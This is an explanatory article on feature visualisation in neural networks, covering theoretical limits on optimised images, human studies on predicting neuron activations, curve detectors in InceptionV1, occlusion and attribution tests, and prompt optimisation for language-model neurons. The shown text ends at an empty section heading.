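An example with two units shows why. Both depend on only one input, the strength x of some stripes. As x rises from 0 to 1, each unit's activation also rises from 0 to 1, along two straight lines. The first unit reaches 0.9 when x is only 0.1, then rises slowly. The second reaches only 0.1 when x is 0.9, then rises steeply.

| Strength of the stripes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
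|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |

Both units have the same strongest image, with bold stripes, and the same weakest image, with no stripes. A decoder gets the same information about both units, so it must make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5 for stripes of medium strength, it is wrong by 0.44 for each unit, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. With steeper response curves, this error can be arbitrarily close to 0.5.

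The optimised image is accurate for both units, since stripes activate both. But the first unit fires for almost anything with a trace of stripes, while the second fires for almost no striped objects. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the optimised image can't reliably show even whether a given photograph puts the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum.

Adding assumptions about the unit helps surprisingly little. The negative results hold for functions that only ever rise, for functions made of flat pieces (like those that a ReLU network computes) and for networks trained to minimise their error on a dataset. They even hold for a simple weighted sum of two or more inputs. Suppose s is the amount of stripes and b the resemblance to a ball, both between 0 and 1, and compare the units

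0.9s + 0.1b and 0.1s + 0.9b

Both units activate most strongly at s = 1 and b = 1 and least at s = 0 and b = 0, so the strongest image for each is a fully striped ball. For stripes without a ball (s = 1, b = 0), however, the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

A known limit on how fast the activation can change helps somewhat. In the example with one input, if the slope could never exceed 1, the curve from 0 to 1 would have to be a straight line, so the extremes would determine the whole curve. With many inputs, Geirhos and colleagues find that such a limit makes it possible to predict reliably only whether an activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and only if the limit is strict enough. Image classifiers are sensitive to tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs, which suggests that ordinary networks are far from meeting this condition.

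### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that any given decoder will fail on some unit, but not how often this happens in trained networks. It also uses the error on the worst possible input, so a decoder could do well on nearly every photograph and still fail by this standard. The curve detector in mixed3b is a trained unit that is much more predictable than the theorem's worst case, because imperfect curves produce intermediate activations. People also predict the responses of some units better than chance after seeing optimised images, which would be very unlikely if trained units responded arbitrarily between their extremes.

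Feature visualisation in practice also differs from the idealised version in the theorem. It provides less information when gradient ascent finds a local peak instead of the true maximum, as it usually does. It can also provide more, because several diverse images locate several peaks, and a regulariser can make the result depend on how strongly each input matters. In the example with stripes and a ball, subtracting ½(s² + b²) from the activation makes the two units' best images differ, as they should, with s = 0.9 and b = 0.1 for the first unit and s = 0.1 and b = 0.9 for the second.

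This works because the units are linear. For a deep unit, a penalised maximum still describes only one region of the possible inputs. To predict the unit's response elsewhere, a researcher has to assume that the response changes gradually and for similar reasons across images. That assumption may often be reasonable, but it needs evidence from ordinary inputs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using optimised images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also show that someone can alter a network to make its optimised images misleading, and they cite work showing that dataset examples can be misleading in the same way.

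### A check on InceptionV1

Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for networks that nobody has tampered with. If an optimised image explains how a network recognises cats in photographs, it should activate the "cat" output through roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat does. If it works through different units, it shows another way to activate that output.

They applied the 2017 method to the output units of InceptionV1. Each of these units corresponds to a category, so there is no doubt about what it is supposed to detect. They then compared the activations that optimised images and photographs produced in each layer, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure replaces the activations with their ranks. For n units without ties, it is

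r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between unit i's ranks for the two images. Suppose four units have activations of 0.2, 5, 1 and 3 for a photograph, and 10, 400, 30 and 20 for an optimised image. Their ranks, from lowest to highest, are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 3, 2, so r is 0.8. The much higher activations of the optimised image do not count against it, because only the order matters.

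A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since any two images share some activity. The researchers therefore rescaled it with two reference values:

score = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same category, r_different is the average between photographs of different categories, and r_optimised is the average between optimised images and photographs of the same category. For cats, a score of 1 means the optimised image resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph from another category, such as pizza, does.

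Averaged over the categories, the score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The low scores continued into layers whose units, according to *Feature Visualization*, detect parts of objects. This is more serious than low scores in the earliest layers, because an image can show the right object with unusual colours and edges. The rise near the end is less reassuring than it seems, because the program optimised the images to activate an output unit, and the layers just before the output have to contribute to that activation.

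Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. Their findings are the most direct evidence against the assumption that constructed images and photographs activate a unit in the same way. They are consistent with the earlier example, in which fine patterns supplied most of the activation in an optimised image but had almost no influence in photographs.

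However, the conclusion is broader than the experiment, which tested one method on only the output units of one network. Most images in the 2017 article show channels in hidden layers. Some of these channels are close to the input, where the two routes have fewer layers in which they could separate. An image of a curve detector might pass a similar check even though an image of the "cat" output fails.

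The scale also puts optimised images at some disadvantage. Photographs of llamas often have fences and grass in common too, and these shared backgrounds raise r_same. An image that showed only what activates the "llama" unit would score lower for leaving out the grass, even though the causal argument for optimisation implies that it should leave the grass out. The correlation also gives every unit in a layer equal weight, including the many that have no effect on the category. A fairer version might weight each unit by its contribution to the output. Even so, missing backgrounds seem unlikely to account for scores near 0 in layers that detect parts of objects.

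Newer methods try to reduce this difference between optimised images and photographs. The regularisers described in Cammarata's work are meant to keep the optimisation close to the activations of real images, and the rank-correlation check would be a natural test of whether they do. VITAL matches the activations of reference photographs directly, so it should score much higher on this check than the 2017 method. Its low FID, which also compares activations, suggests that it would.

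For a method like VITAL, however, a high score would be weaker evidence, because the optimisation aims at the same kind of similarity that the check measures. An image could reproduce the activations that photographs of llamas share, including those for grass, and pass the check without showing which of them matter to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, and note that similar activations in two layers do not prove that an image reached them by the same route.

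## Which images help people predict a neuron better?

Researchers study the images that activate a unit to learn how it will respond to other inputs. Experiments can test whether the images help by showing participants images that strongly activate the unit and asking them to predict its response to new photographs. If optimised images isolate causes better than dataset examples do, people who see optimised images should make better predictions.

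### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on hidden units. Participants saw two test photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In some trials, participants also saw nine reference images that activated the channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These references were either ImageNet photographs or images made with the 2017 method. Other trials had no references.

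Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels from nine layers. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. The researchers had included photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better than optimised images. When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often reported high confidence.

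A second experiment used 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no expertise. It also varied the number of references and whether they included images with low activations. Photographs did better in all four arrangements. In 2021 the same group repeated the original comparison online with 260 people and nine of the channels.

| Experiment | References | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
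| First, 10 experts | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One high | 65% | 73% |
| Online, 260 people | Nine high, nine low | 65% | 84% |

The 82% from the first experiment is the most favourable result for optimised images. With the same number of references but other people and channels, people's accuracy with these images fell to 72% and then 65%, while their accuracy with photographs never fell below 84%.

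Expertise made no significant difference, so the optimised images were not simply too specialised for beginners. The choice of channels didn't explain much either. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment came from Olah and colleagues or Borowski and colleagues, who had picked them because their optimised images were easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, but photographs still helped them more than optimised images did.

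Results differed greatly between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel in layer mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised references, but nine did with photographs. For a channel in mixed5b, it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues noticed that difficult channels often had references that were very varied or had no obvious common theme. They were also often surprised that participants found the right answer. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were as explanations of the photographs, and the average rating was neutral.

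### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Someone can succeed at this task without knowing what activates the neuron. A participant who wrongly believes that a stitch detector responds to gloves will still choose a photograph of a baseball player over one of a lake. The next experiment tested causal understanding. Zimmermann and colleagues say that reviewers and commenters on the first study, including Chris Olah, prompted it.

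In this 2021 experiment, participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a channel and two copies of it, each with a grey or coloured square over one part. They had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, in a photograph of a baseball and a glove, one square might cover the stitches and the other the glove. Someone who knows that the stitches activate the channel should choose the copy that still shows them.

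Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers, with ten photographs per channel. They covered part of each photograph with a square 90 pixels wide, 40% of the image's width and about 16% of its area. Each square had the average colour of the pixels it covered. A program tried every position and kept the two that left the channel's activation lowest and highest. The researchers divided 250 online participants equally among five conditions.

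| Condition | Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No references | 60% |
| Optimised | Nine images made with the 2017 method | 67–68% |
| Natural | Nine photographs with high activations | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four optimised images | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Nine photographs, blurred except for one square | 66–67% |

In the mixed condition, participants saw both kinds of image together, as researchers often do. The combination did not do better than either kind alone, as it should have if optimised images supplied precision and photographs made them easier to understand. In the blurred condition, the sharp square marked the region that activated the channel most when the rest was blurred, so these references nearly showed participants where to look.

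Each of the four kinds of reference image improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, and none was significantly better than another. Photographs no longer had the large advantage seen in the first experiment, but optimised images also lacked the advantage they should have if the causal argument is right.

Lack of effort probably does not explain the result. The researchers excluded people who failed practice questions, missed obvious answers or finished too quickly. Two of the researchers also completed every condition and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, even though they had designed the task.

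Simple rules did nearly as well as participants with references. Always choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast was right 63% of the time. Three of the researchers judged which copy left more of the main object visible, choosing at random where the main object was unclear, and their choices were right 63% of the time too. Taking their majority vote raised this to about 70%, higher than participants' average with any kind of reference image. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so this comparison slightly favours the rule. But a participant could still score close to 67% without learning anything about the channel.

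Participants did not all follow the same rule. Zimmermann and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of trials on which two people agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50% and two people agree on 70% of trials, kappa is 0.4. The average values in the experiment went no higher than about 0.4. Agreement was relatively low among people who saw optimised images, possibly because each of them interpreted the unfamiliar pictures differently.

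Some channels were much easier to predict than others. Participants did well on unit 743 of layer mixed5a, which apparently responded to a combination of yellow and black that was visible in both kinds of reference image, but they did worse than chance on unit 430 of mixed3b. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Larger and newer networks

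The first two studies used only InceptionV1, the network on which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test in which people choose between two photographs, using nine networks. They thought larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units, each unit is less likely to have to represent several features. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

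The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units per network, with at least 63 participants for each network and type of reference image. The 2017 settings worked poorly on other networks, so a program adjusted them for each unit. It ran at least 2,500 steps and gave the diversity term the largest weight at which the optimised images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. The study had no optimised images for the two vision transformers because the available method relied on adding large-scale noise, which the researchers considered hard to justify.

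People predicted units better with photographs than with optimised images in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. Their accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved it. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. With optimised images, units in more accurate classifiers tended to be harder to predict.

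One comparison suggests that adversarial noise is part of the problem. Optimised images helped people predict neurons substantially better in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than in an ordinary one. The trained network responds less to fine, meaningless patterns, so gradient ascent produces clearer pictures. Even for this network, photographs helped far more than optimised images.

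Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to the quality of an optimised image. People who felt sure of an answer were more likely to be right for nearly all of the seven networks when they saw photographs, but for two at most when they saw optimised images.

Human experiments are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000 and covered fewer than 800 units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* had already proposed a computer version of the human task, under the name "in-silico psychophysics". Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then replaced the participants with a program that compares images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of references E, the program calculates

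Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where E⁺ contains the references with high activations and E⁻ those with low ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the test photograph with high activation and q⁻ is the one with low activation. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability changes.

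Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, so its Δ is 0.3. The other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4, so its Δ is −0.05. The first Δ is 0.35 larger than the second, so the program gives the correct answer the higher probability. The unit's score is the average probability of the correct answer over 20 such pairs.

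These scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Random variation in the human data would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to select 42 units that should be very easy and 42 that should be very hard in each of two networks, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

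The program then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks, with photographs as references. InceptionV1 ranked first. More accurate networks generally scored lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Much of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. One ResNet-50's average score peaked after the first pass through the training data, then declined as its accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that more complex detectors gradually replaced simple ones, such as colour detectors.

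*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the most recent human study, reached a similar conclusion about newer networks. It tested sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in words. After quality checks, the analysis included 377 people.

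The clicking task had a score from 0 to 100, where 50 corresponds to the average activity in the photograph. A transformer trained on ordinary category labels scored 86. Four newer models of the same size class, trained on broader data or without labels, scored between 71 and 80. The descriptions gave a similar result. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking task. All participants saw the optimised image and the photographs together, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

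### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

One objection to the choice between two photographs is that photographs resemble each other, which could give example photographs an advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that supporters of optimisation consider its independence from natural images an advantage, because it is supposed to show more precisely what the unit responds to. If it does, that precision should have helped people make predictions about photographs.

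This is a good reason to use photographs for predicting which other photographs will activate a unit, but it doesn't show which kind of image better identifies the cause. The reference photographs and the strongly activating test photograph came from the top of the same ranking, so they probably shared features that correlate with the cause as well as the cause itself. For a stitch detector, both would contain balls and gloves. A participant who matched gloves would score as well as one who matched stitches, and optimised images without gloves would lack a useful clue.

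The automated scores make this concern more serious. The program is given only images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, and it measures only how similar the images look. Yet its scores predict which units people find easy almost as well as the human data allow. People may use other strategies that happen to succeed on the same units, but the task does not require them to separate a cause from its correlates.

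Colin and colleagues found another shortcut. They kept the low-activation references but replaced the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which gave almost no information about what activated the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Apparently, they could rule out the test photograph that resembled the low-activation references and choose the other. Several participants in the original experiment had described this strategy.

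The size of this advantage also affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. But the transformer scored about 27 percentage points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. Small differences between networks in the earlier results are therefore unreliable.

Elimination cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs over optimised images, however. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants one high-activation reference and no low-activation ones, participants were right 73% of the time with photographs and 65% with optimised images. The gap was 19 percentage points with nine high-activation and nine low-activation references, so some of the larger gap could come from low-activation photographs being easier to use than their optimised counterparts.

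Another objection is that the test photographs were too easy. They came from the two extremes of a channel's activation range, where photographs usually differ a lot. Borowski and colleagues chose them to find out how well people could do under the best conditions, and warn that accuracy might be lower in less favourable ones.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested less extreme photographs, starting with ones around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, even with natural references. For optimised images, which they tested on ResNet-50, a harder version of the task reduced accuracy almost to chance. The researchers considered whether moderately activating photographs might belong to a separate group with a different cause. However, the distribution of activations for each of 15 InceptionV1 units had one smooth peak, with no separate group at the top.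 This makes the explanation less likely, but a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of input.

Using easy photographs therefore made both kinds of reference image look more informative than they are, but it does not explain why optimised images did worse.

### How sensitive is the occlusion test?

The occlusion experiment avoids the main problem with matching photographs, because both choices are copies of the same picture. But it could have missed a real advantage of a few percentage points for either kind of image. Results with different references were within about two points of each other, and the margins of error were three to five points.

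In the blurred condition, the references highlighted the most important region in nine photographs, yet participants did no better than with ordinary photographs. Either they could not apply this information to a new photograph, or the two covered copies were often too similar to tell apart. In both cases, participants might have scored only slightly above 67% even with a reference image that isolated the cause perfectly.

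A large square is also a crude way to change an image. It could hide the stitches and most of the ball at once, and the two squares could overlap, so the test may fail to separate the properties that optimisation is supposed to separate, such as a snout and the face around it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely a square can cover the cause, and they recommend more complex interventions. They also checked whether the squares made the photographs too unnatural for the network. For 97.8% of the images, the network's five most likely categories before and after the change overlapped. This is reassuring about the final classification, but a hidden channel could still respond to the edges of a square.

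The 2021 result might also apply only to the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues' occlusion test of MACO partly supports this, since MACO images helped people while images from the 2017 method made no significant difference. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the two versions of MACO in the test did not differ significantly. It also cautions that testing one neuron at a time may be inadvisable if networks spread features across several neurons.

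Görgün and colleagues also report that VITAL did best in a user study where people chose between options. But these studies compared optimised images only with one another or with no images. They show that newer optimised images can help more than older ones, but they didn't test whether either kind helps more than photographs. In the experiments that compared optimised images with photographs directly, people did worse with optimised images at predicting which photograph activates a unit, and about equally well at predicting the effect of a square.

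### What people learn and what the image contains

*Feature Visualization* makes a claim about the image, that optimisation separates causes from correlates, but the experiments measure what people can predict after seeing it. For a correct prediction, the image has to contain something that also activates the unit in photographs, and the participant has to recognise it, find it in a new photograph and judge how much of it a square covers. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these points.

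The results with photographs show that people can score low even when the images contain a cause of activation. All nine natural references activated the unit strongly, so each must have contained one, yet participants scored only 66 to 67% in the occlusion test. Optimised images, with which participants scored 67%, could likewise contain the cause, perhaps even in a purer form, without people being able to use it. This is what happened with unit 55 of mixed4e, if Cammarata is right that it detects V shapes.

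Other evidence points to a problem with the images themselves. Borowski and colleagues found that their optimised images activated channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation as soon as the activation reached the level of the best photographs, the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The familiar shapes appeared only when the optimisation raised the activation far beyond its natural range.

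This suggests that gradient ascent first raises the activation through many faint changes, as in the example of the 10,000 fine patterns. The shapes that appear later may still be relevant, because they may also activate the unit in photographs. The low similarity scores that Geirhos and colleagues found in most layers of InceptionV1 are more direct evidence on this question, since they involve no human judgement.

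A high score would not prove causal understanding either. Someone who always assumes that the main object matters will often be right, because classifiers learn to recognise objects. A fairer test of causal insight would use cases where this assumption is wrong. For a unit that responds to bird feeders, participants could see two copies of a photograph, one with the bird covered and one with the feeder covered, and choose which activates the unit more. If people chose the copy with the visible feeder more often after studying optimised images than after studying photographs, that would be evidence for the advantage that the 2017 article claimed.

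## How do researchers check what really causes a neuron to fire?

Researchers can use dataset examples and optimised images to form hypotheses about what makes a neuron fire. A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to stitches can test this by making inputs that differ only in their stitches and measuring the neuron's activation on each. Unlike the prediction experiments, this test doesn't depend on how people interpret an image.

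### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough example concerns ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* claims that curves themselves cause the units to fire, rather than something that accompanies curves. It also claims that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, have no other function, and together cover all orientations.

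The optimised images of these units always showed curves, even when a diversity term pushed the images to differ. They also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. Combing appears in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, which suggests that it isn't just an artifact. Curves in photographs may often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel, or combing may be a side effect of how earlier layers detect edges. The researchers did not favour any explanation.

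Many of the photographs that most activate unit 379 contain clocks, so it could have been a clock detector rather than a curve detector. To find out what the unit responds to across its whole range of activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images without a curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. The unit was highly selective at strong activations, but these are so rare that most of the images with curves activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore multiplied each level of activation by its frequency to estimate how much it contributes to the unit's total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output.

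The researchers attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer judge faint curves. To look for missed curves, the researchers calculated which units in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, then optimised a picture to activate those units. Many of these pictures contained curves. But some of the earlier units detect curves themselves, so pictures optimised for them would probably contain curves whatever the photograph showed.

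### Drawings, weights and a hand-built copy

The researchers drew simple arcs, varied their radius and orientation, and measured each unit's response. The best arcs raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ImageNet images. The arcs contained no clock hands or numerals, and no optimiser had adjusted them to exploit the network. The researchers base their causal claim on the optimised images and the attribution, but the drawings seem stronger evidence.

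Drawings can also test alternative explanations that photographs don't neatly separate. For example, a curve detector might respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation. When the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines, the units responded if one of the lines matched the direction of their preferred curve. The response grew as the corner was gradually rounded. Straight edges therefore activate the units somewhat, but curvature adds to the effect. One weakness was that some barely visible changes in radius or orientation shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

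But drawings alone can mislead. Unit 406 of layer mixed4a appears to detect upward curves, but it also responds to curves at two other angles. Researchers explained this using photographs, which showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and concluded that the unit detects tilted circles.

Researchers can also gather evidence without images by reading a neuron's weights. The weights of a mixed3b unit show exactly which units in the previous layer can raise or lower its activation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the calculation back towards the pixels. Edge detectors feed line detectors, and detectors for lines and simpler curves feed the final curve detectors. The weight from a line detector to a curve detector is positive where the line would lie along the curve. The curve detector is very unlikely to be a hidden clock detector, because it receives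 no strong signal from anything specific to clocks. This argument assumes that the researchers have interpreted the earlier units correctly.

They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following this account, instead of training it. Its curve detectors approximated the trained ones on drawings of curves with a range of radii and orientations. If the account had omitted an essential step, the copy should have failed on these drawings. The copy does not handle the colours and textures that the original does, so it reproduces only part of what the original units do.

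| Evidence | Explanation it counts against | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the whole range of activation | The unit responds to curves only in extreme cases | Whether curves or their companions cause the activation |
| Drawn curves and corners | The unit needs a clock, or responds equally to any edge | How much of its ordinary activity comes from curves |
| Weights | A strong second cause that happened not to appear in the images | Whether the labels of the earlier units are right |
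| Hand-built copy | The proposed calculation lacks an essential step | How the original handles colour and texture |

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later applied the drawn-curve test to features from a sparse autoencoder. The original units leave gaps in the range of orientations they respond to, and some of the new features responded to curves in those gaps. The paper also examined unit 359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one for both.

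The researcher suspected that the combined feature was an artifact of the autoencoder. A stronger penalty on feature activations made it shrink, while the features for single orientations grew. This is consistent with two separate curve features sharing one neuron. But the penalty itself favours representing a curve with one feature rather than two, so the combined feature might shrink even if later layers use it. Measuring what later layers do with each signal would be a better test. The paper presents its findings as examples rather than a systematic survey.

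### Controlled edits

Researchers can easily draw an arc but not a realistic dog's snout, so for most units they have to edit existing inputs or generate new ones. Ideally, an edit changes only the suspected cause, but this is difficult. Painting over the stitches on a baseball, for instance, also removes red, reduces the contrast and makes the surface smoother. If the activation falls, any of these changes could be responsible. A researcher could try stitches in another colour, then red marks without the stitch pattern, and see which keep the unit active.

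The choice of edits limits what the test can reveal. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them will never show the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, someone who always changes a text's sentiment and topic together cannot tell which one affects a model.

*COSY*, a method from 2024, runs such tests automatically on written descriptions of neurons. An image generator makes pictures from a description, and the program compares the neuron's response to them with its response to control images. This tests how precise the description is, which is not possible with the top dataset examples. If the description is "glove" but the neuron responds to stitches, pictures of gloves alone should leave it inactive. However, the generator might add a baseball, whose stitches would activate the neuron, and the wrong description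 would then pass.

### Occlusion and attribution

In an occlusion test, the cover itself can affect the network. A large square, like the one in the human occlusion experiment, may also hide several things at once. Covering one thing at a time can still give the wrong answer when causes interact.

Suppose one unit fires only if both stitches and the outline of a ball are visible, and another fires if either is visible. Both have an activation of 1 for a photograph of a baseball.

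| Unit | Activation | Stitches covered | Outline covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: max(0, s + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either: min(1, s + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the unit that needs both the stitches and the ball, covering either one removes all of the activation, so the two drops add up to 2, twice the original value. The unit that can fire on either part alone keeps its full activation when one is covered and turns off only when both are. A researcher who covered only one part at a time would conclude that neither part mattered to this unit.

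Attribution methods that rely on gradients make the same mistake. A common version multiplies each input by its gradient. For the photograph of the baseball, each product is 1 for the unit that needs both inputs and 0 for the unit that needs only one of them, because a small change to either input leaves the second unit's activation at 1. The calculation for the curve detectors was exact because it covered a single weighted sum. Across several layers, attribution is an estimate, so it is best used to choose which parts of an input to edit.

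### Images made for living neurons

Neuroscientists can also either collect images or construct them. For decades they showed animals pictures of faces, trees and houses and recorded which ones activated a neuron. But people choose these pictures and may leave out whatever the neuron responds to most. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* (2026), the neuroscientist Binxu Wang says that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be a trap.

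Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used the responses of neurons in the primate visual system to guide an image generator. A living neuron has no gradient that a program could calculate, so the search has to proceed by trial and error. The generator makes images, the researchers record the neuron's response to each, and the generator uses those responses to make the next set. The recordings also test the images, because an image that activates an artificial network only because of a flaw in that network will be dropped from the search unless it activates the living neuron too.

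According to the title of their paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, the tuning of these neurons "aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy". A manifold here is a family of images that can change gradually into one another. In other words, the images that drive the neurons are related to families of objects and textures, and that relationship can change. The generator still limits which images can appear, as it does for artificial networks. A strong response shows only that the whole image drives the neuron, so researchers have to edit the image further to find the relevant part.

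*Curve Detectors* mentions a similar experiment on a neuron in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. One of the images that activated the neuron most was a circle with lines pointing outwards. This resembles combing and is weak evidence that combing is not unique to artificial networks.

### Optimising text

Language models are harder to study by optimisation because text is discrete. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers gradually, but the result usually matches no token. Replacing it with the nearest token's embedding can greatly reduce the neuron's activation.

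Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore adapted a search method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Other researchers had developed it to find prompts that make a model produce objectionable text. It works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt of random tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the embedding at each position.
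3. Use the gradient to make a shortlist of promising replacement tokens for each position.
4. Create many new prompts, each with a single token replaced by one from the shortlist.
5. Run these prompts through the model, keep the best one and repeat.

If g is the gradient at some position, replacing the old token with a new one should change the activation by about

g · (e_new − e_old)

where e is a token's embedding. Suppose g is (0.5, 2) and the old token's embedding is (1, 0). A token at (3, 0) has an estimated effect of 1, and a token at (1, 1) has an estimated effect of 2. But the gradient describes only very small changes, while a new token is a large jump. The estimate can be badly wrong, which is why the program has to run each new prompt through the model.

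The resulting prompts are often gibberish for much the same reason that unconstrained images are noisy. Only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences are readable, and the objective doesn't favour them. For example, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that didn't contain the word "dog" but would make the language model Pythia-12B predict it as the next token. The strongest prompt began "canine reading Bh triv" and continued with stray punctuation.

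They added a penalty for improbable text to make the prompts more readable:

a(t) − λH(t)

Here a(t) is the neuron's activation for prompt t, and H(t) is the average of −log p over the prompt's tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the preceding ones. The best value of λ varies between neurons, so the method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each with a different λ. It tests 256 new prompts in each of 300 rounds. The user can then choose between readable prompts and ones that strongly activate the neuron.

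Above an activation of 5, one neuron in Pythia's layer 10 responds mainly to phrases that introduce examples, but at lower activations it responds to many unrelated prompts. A search for prompts that activate it strongly found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if", which would rarely or never occur in a dataset. The combinations suggest that several phrases raise the activation separately and that the optimiser put them together. They are useful for working out the mechanism, but they shouldn't be taken as typical of what the neuron responds to.

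Optimised text activated this neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens. When the text had to be about as probable as ordinary writing, the advantage shrank to between 1 and 1.5 units of activation. For random directions in the model, a search through 100 million tokens found text that produced slightly stronger activation than optimised text of ordinary probability. The highest activation also varied by chance, from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the same neuron, so a single unsuccessful run is weak evidence that no text activates the neuron more strongly.

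Prompts that strongly activated a neuron did not always show what caused it to fire. Optimised prompts activated one layer 3 neuron more strongly than the best dataset example did, but they contained a mixture of component names, list numbers and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not find a common pattern.

They also tested which tokens in a finished prompt mattered. For each position, they tried 32 replacements and recorded the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is large, the neuron depends on that exact token. This is a form of occlusion that replaces a token with other tokens instead of a blank, although the new sentence may be ungrammatical.

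### A model that writes the examples

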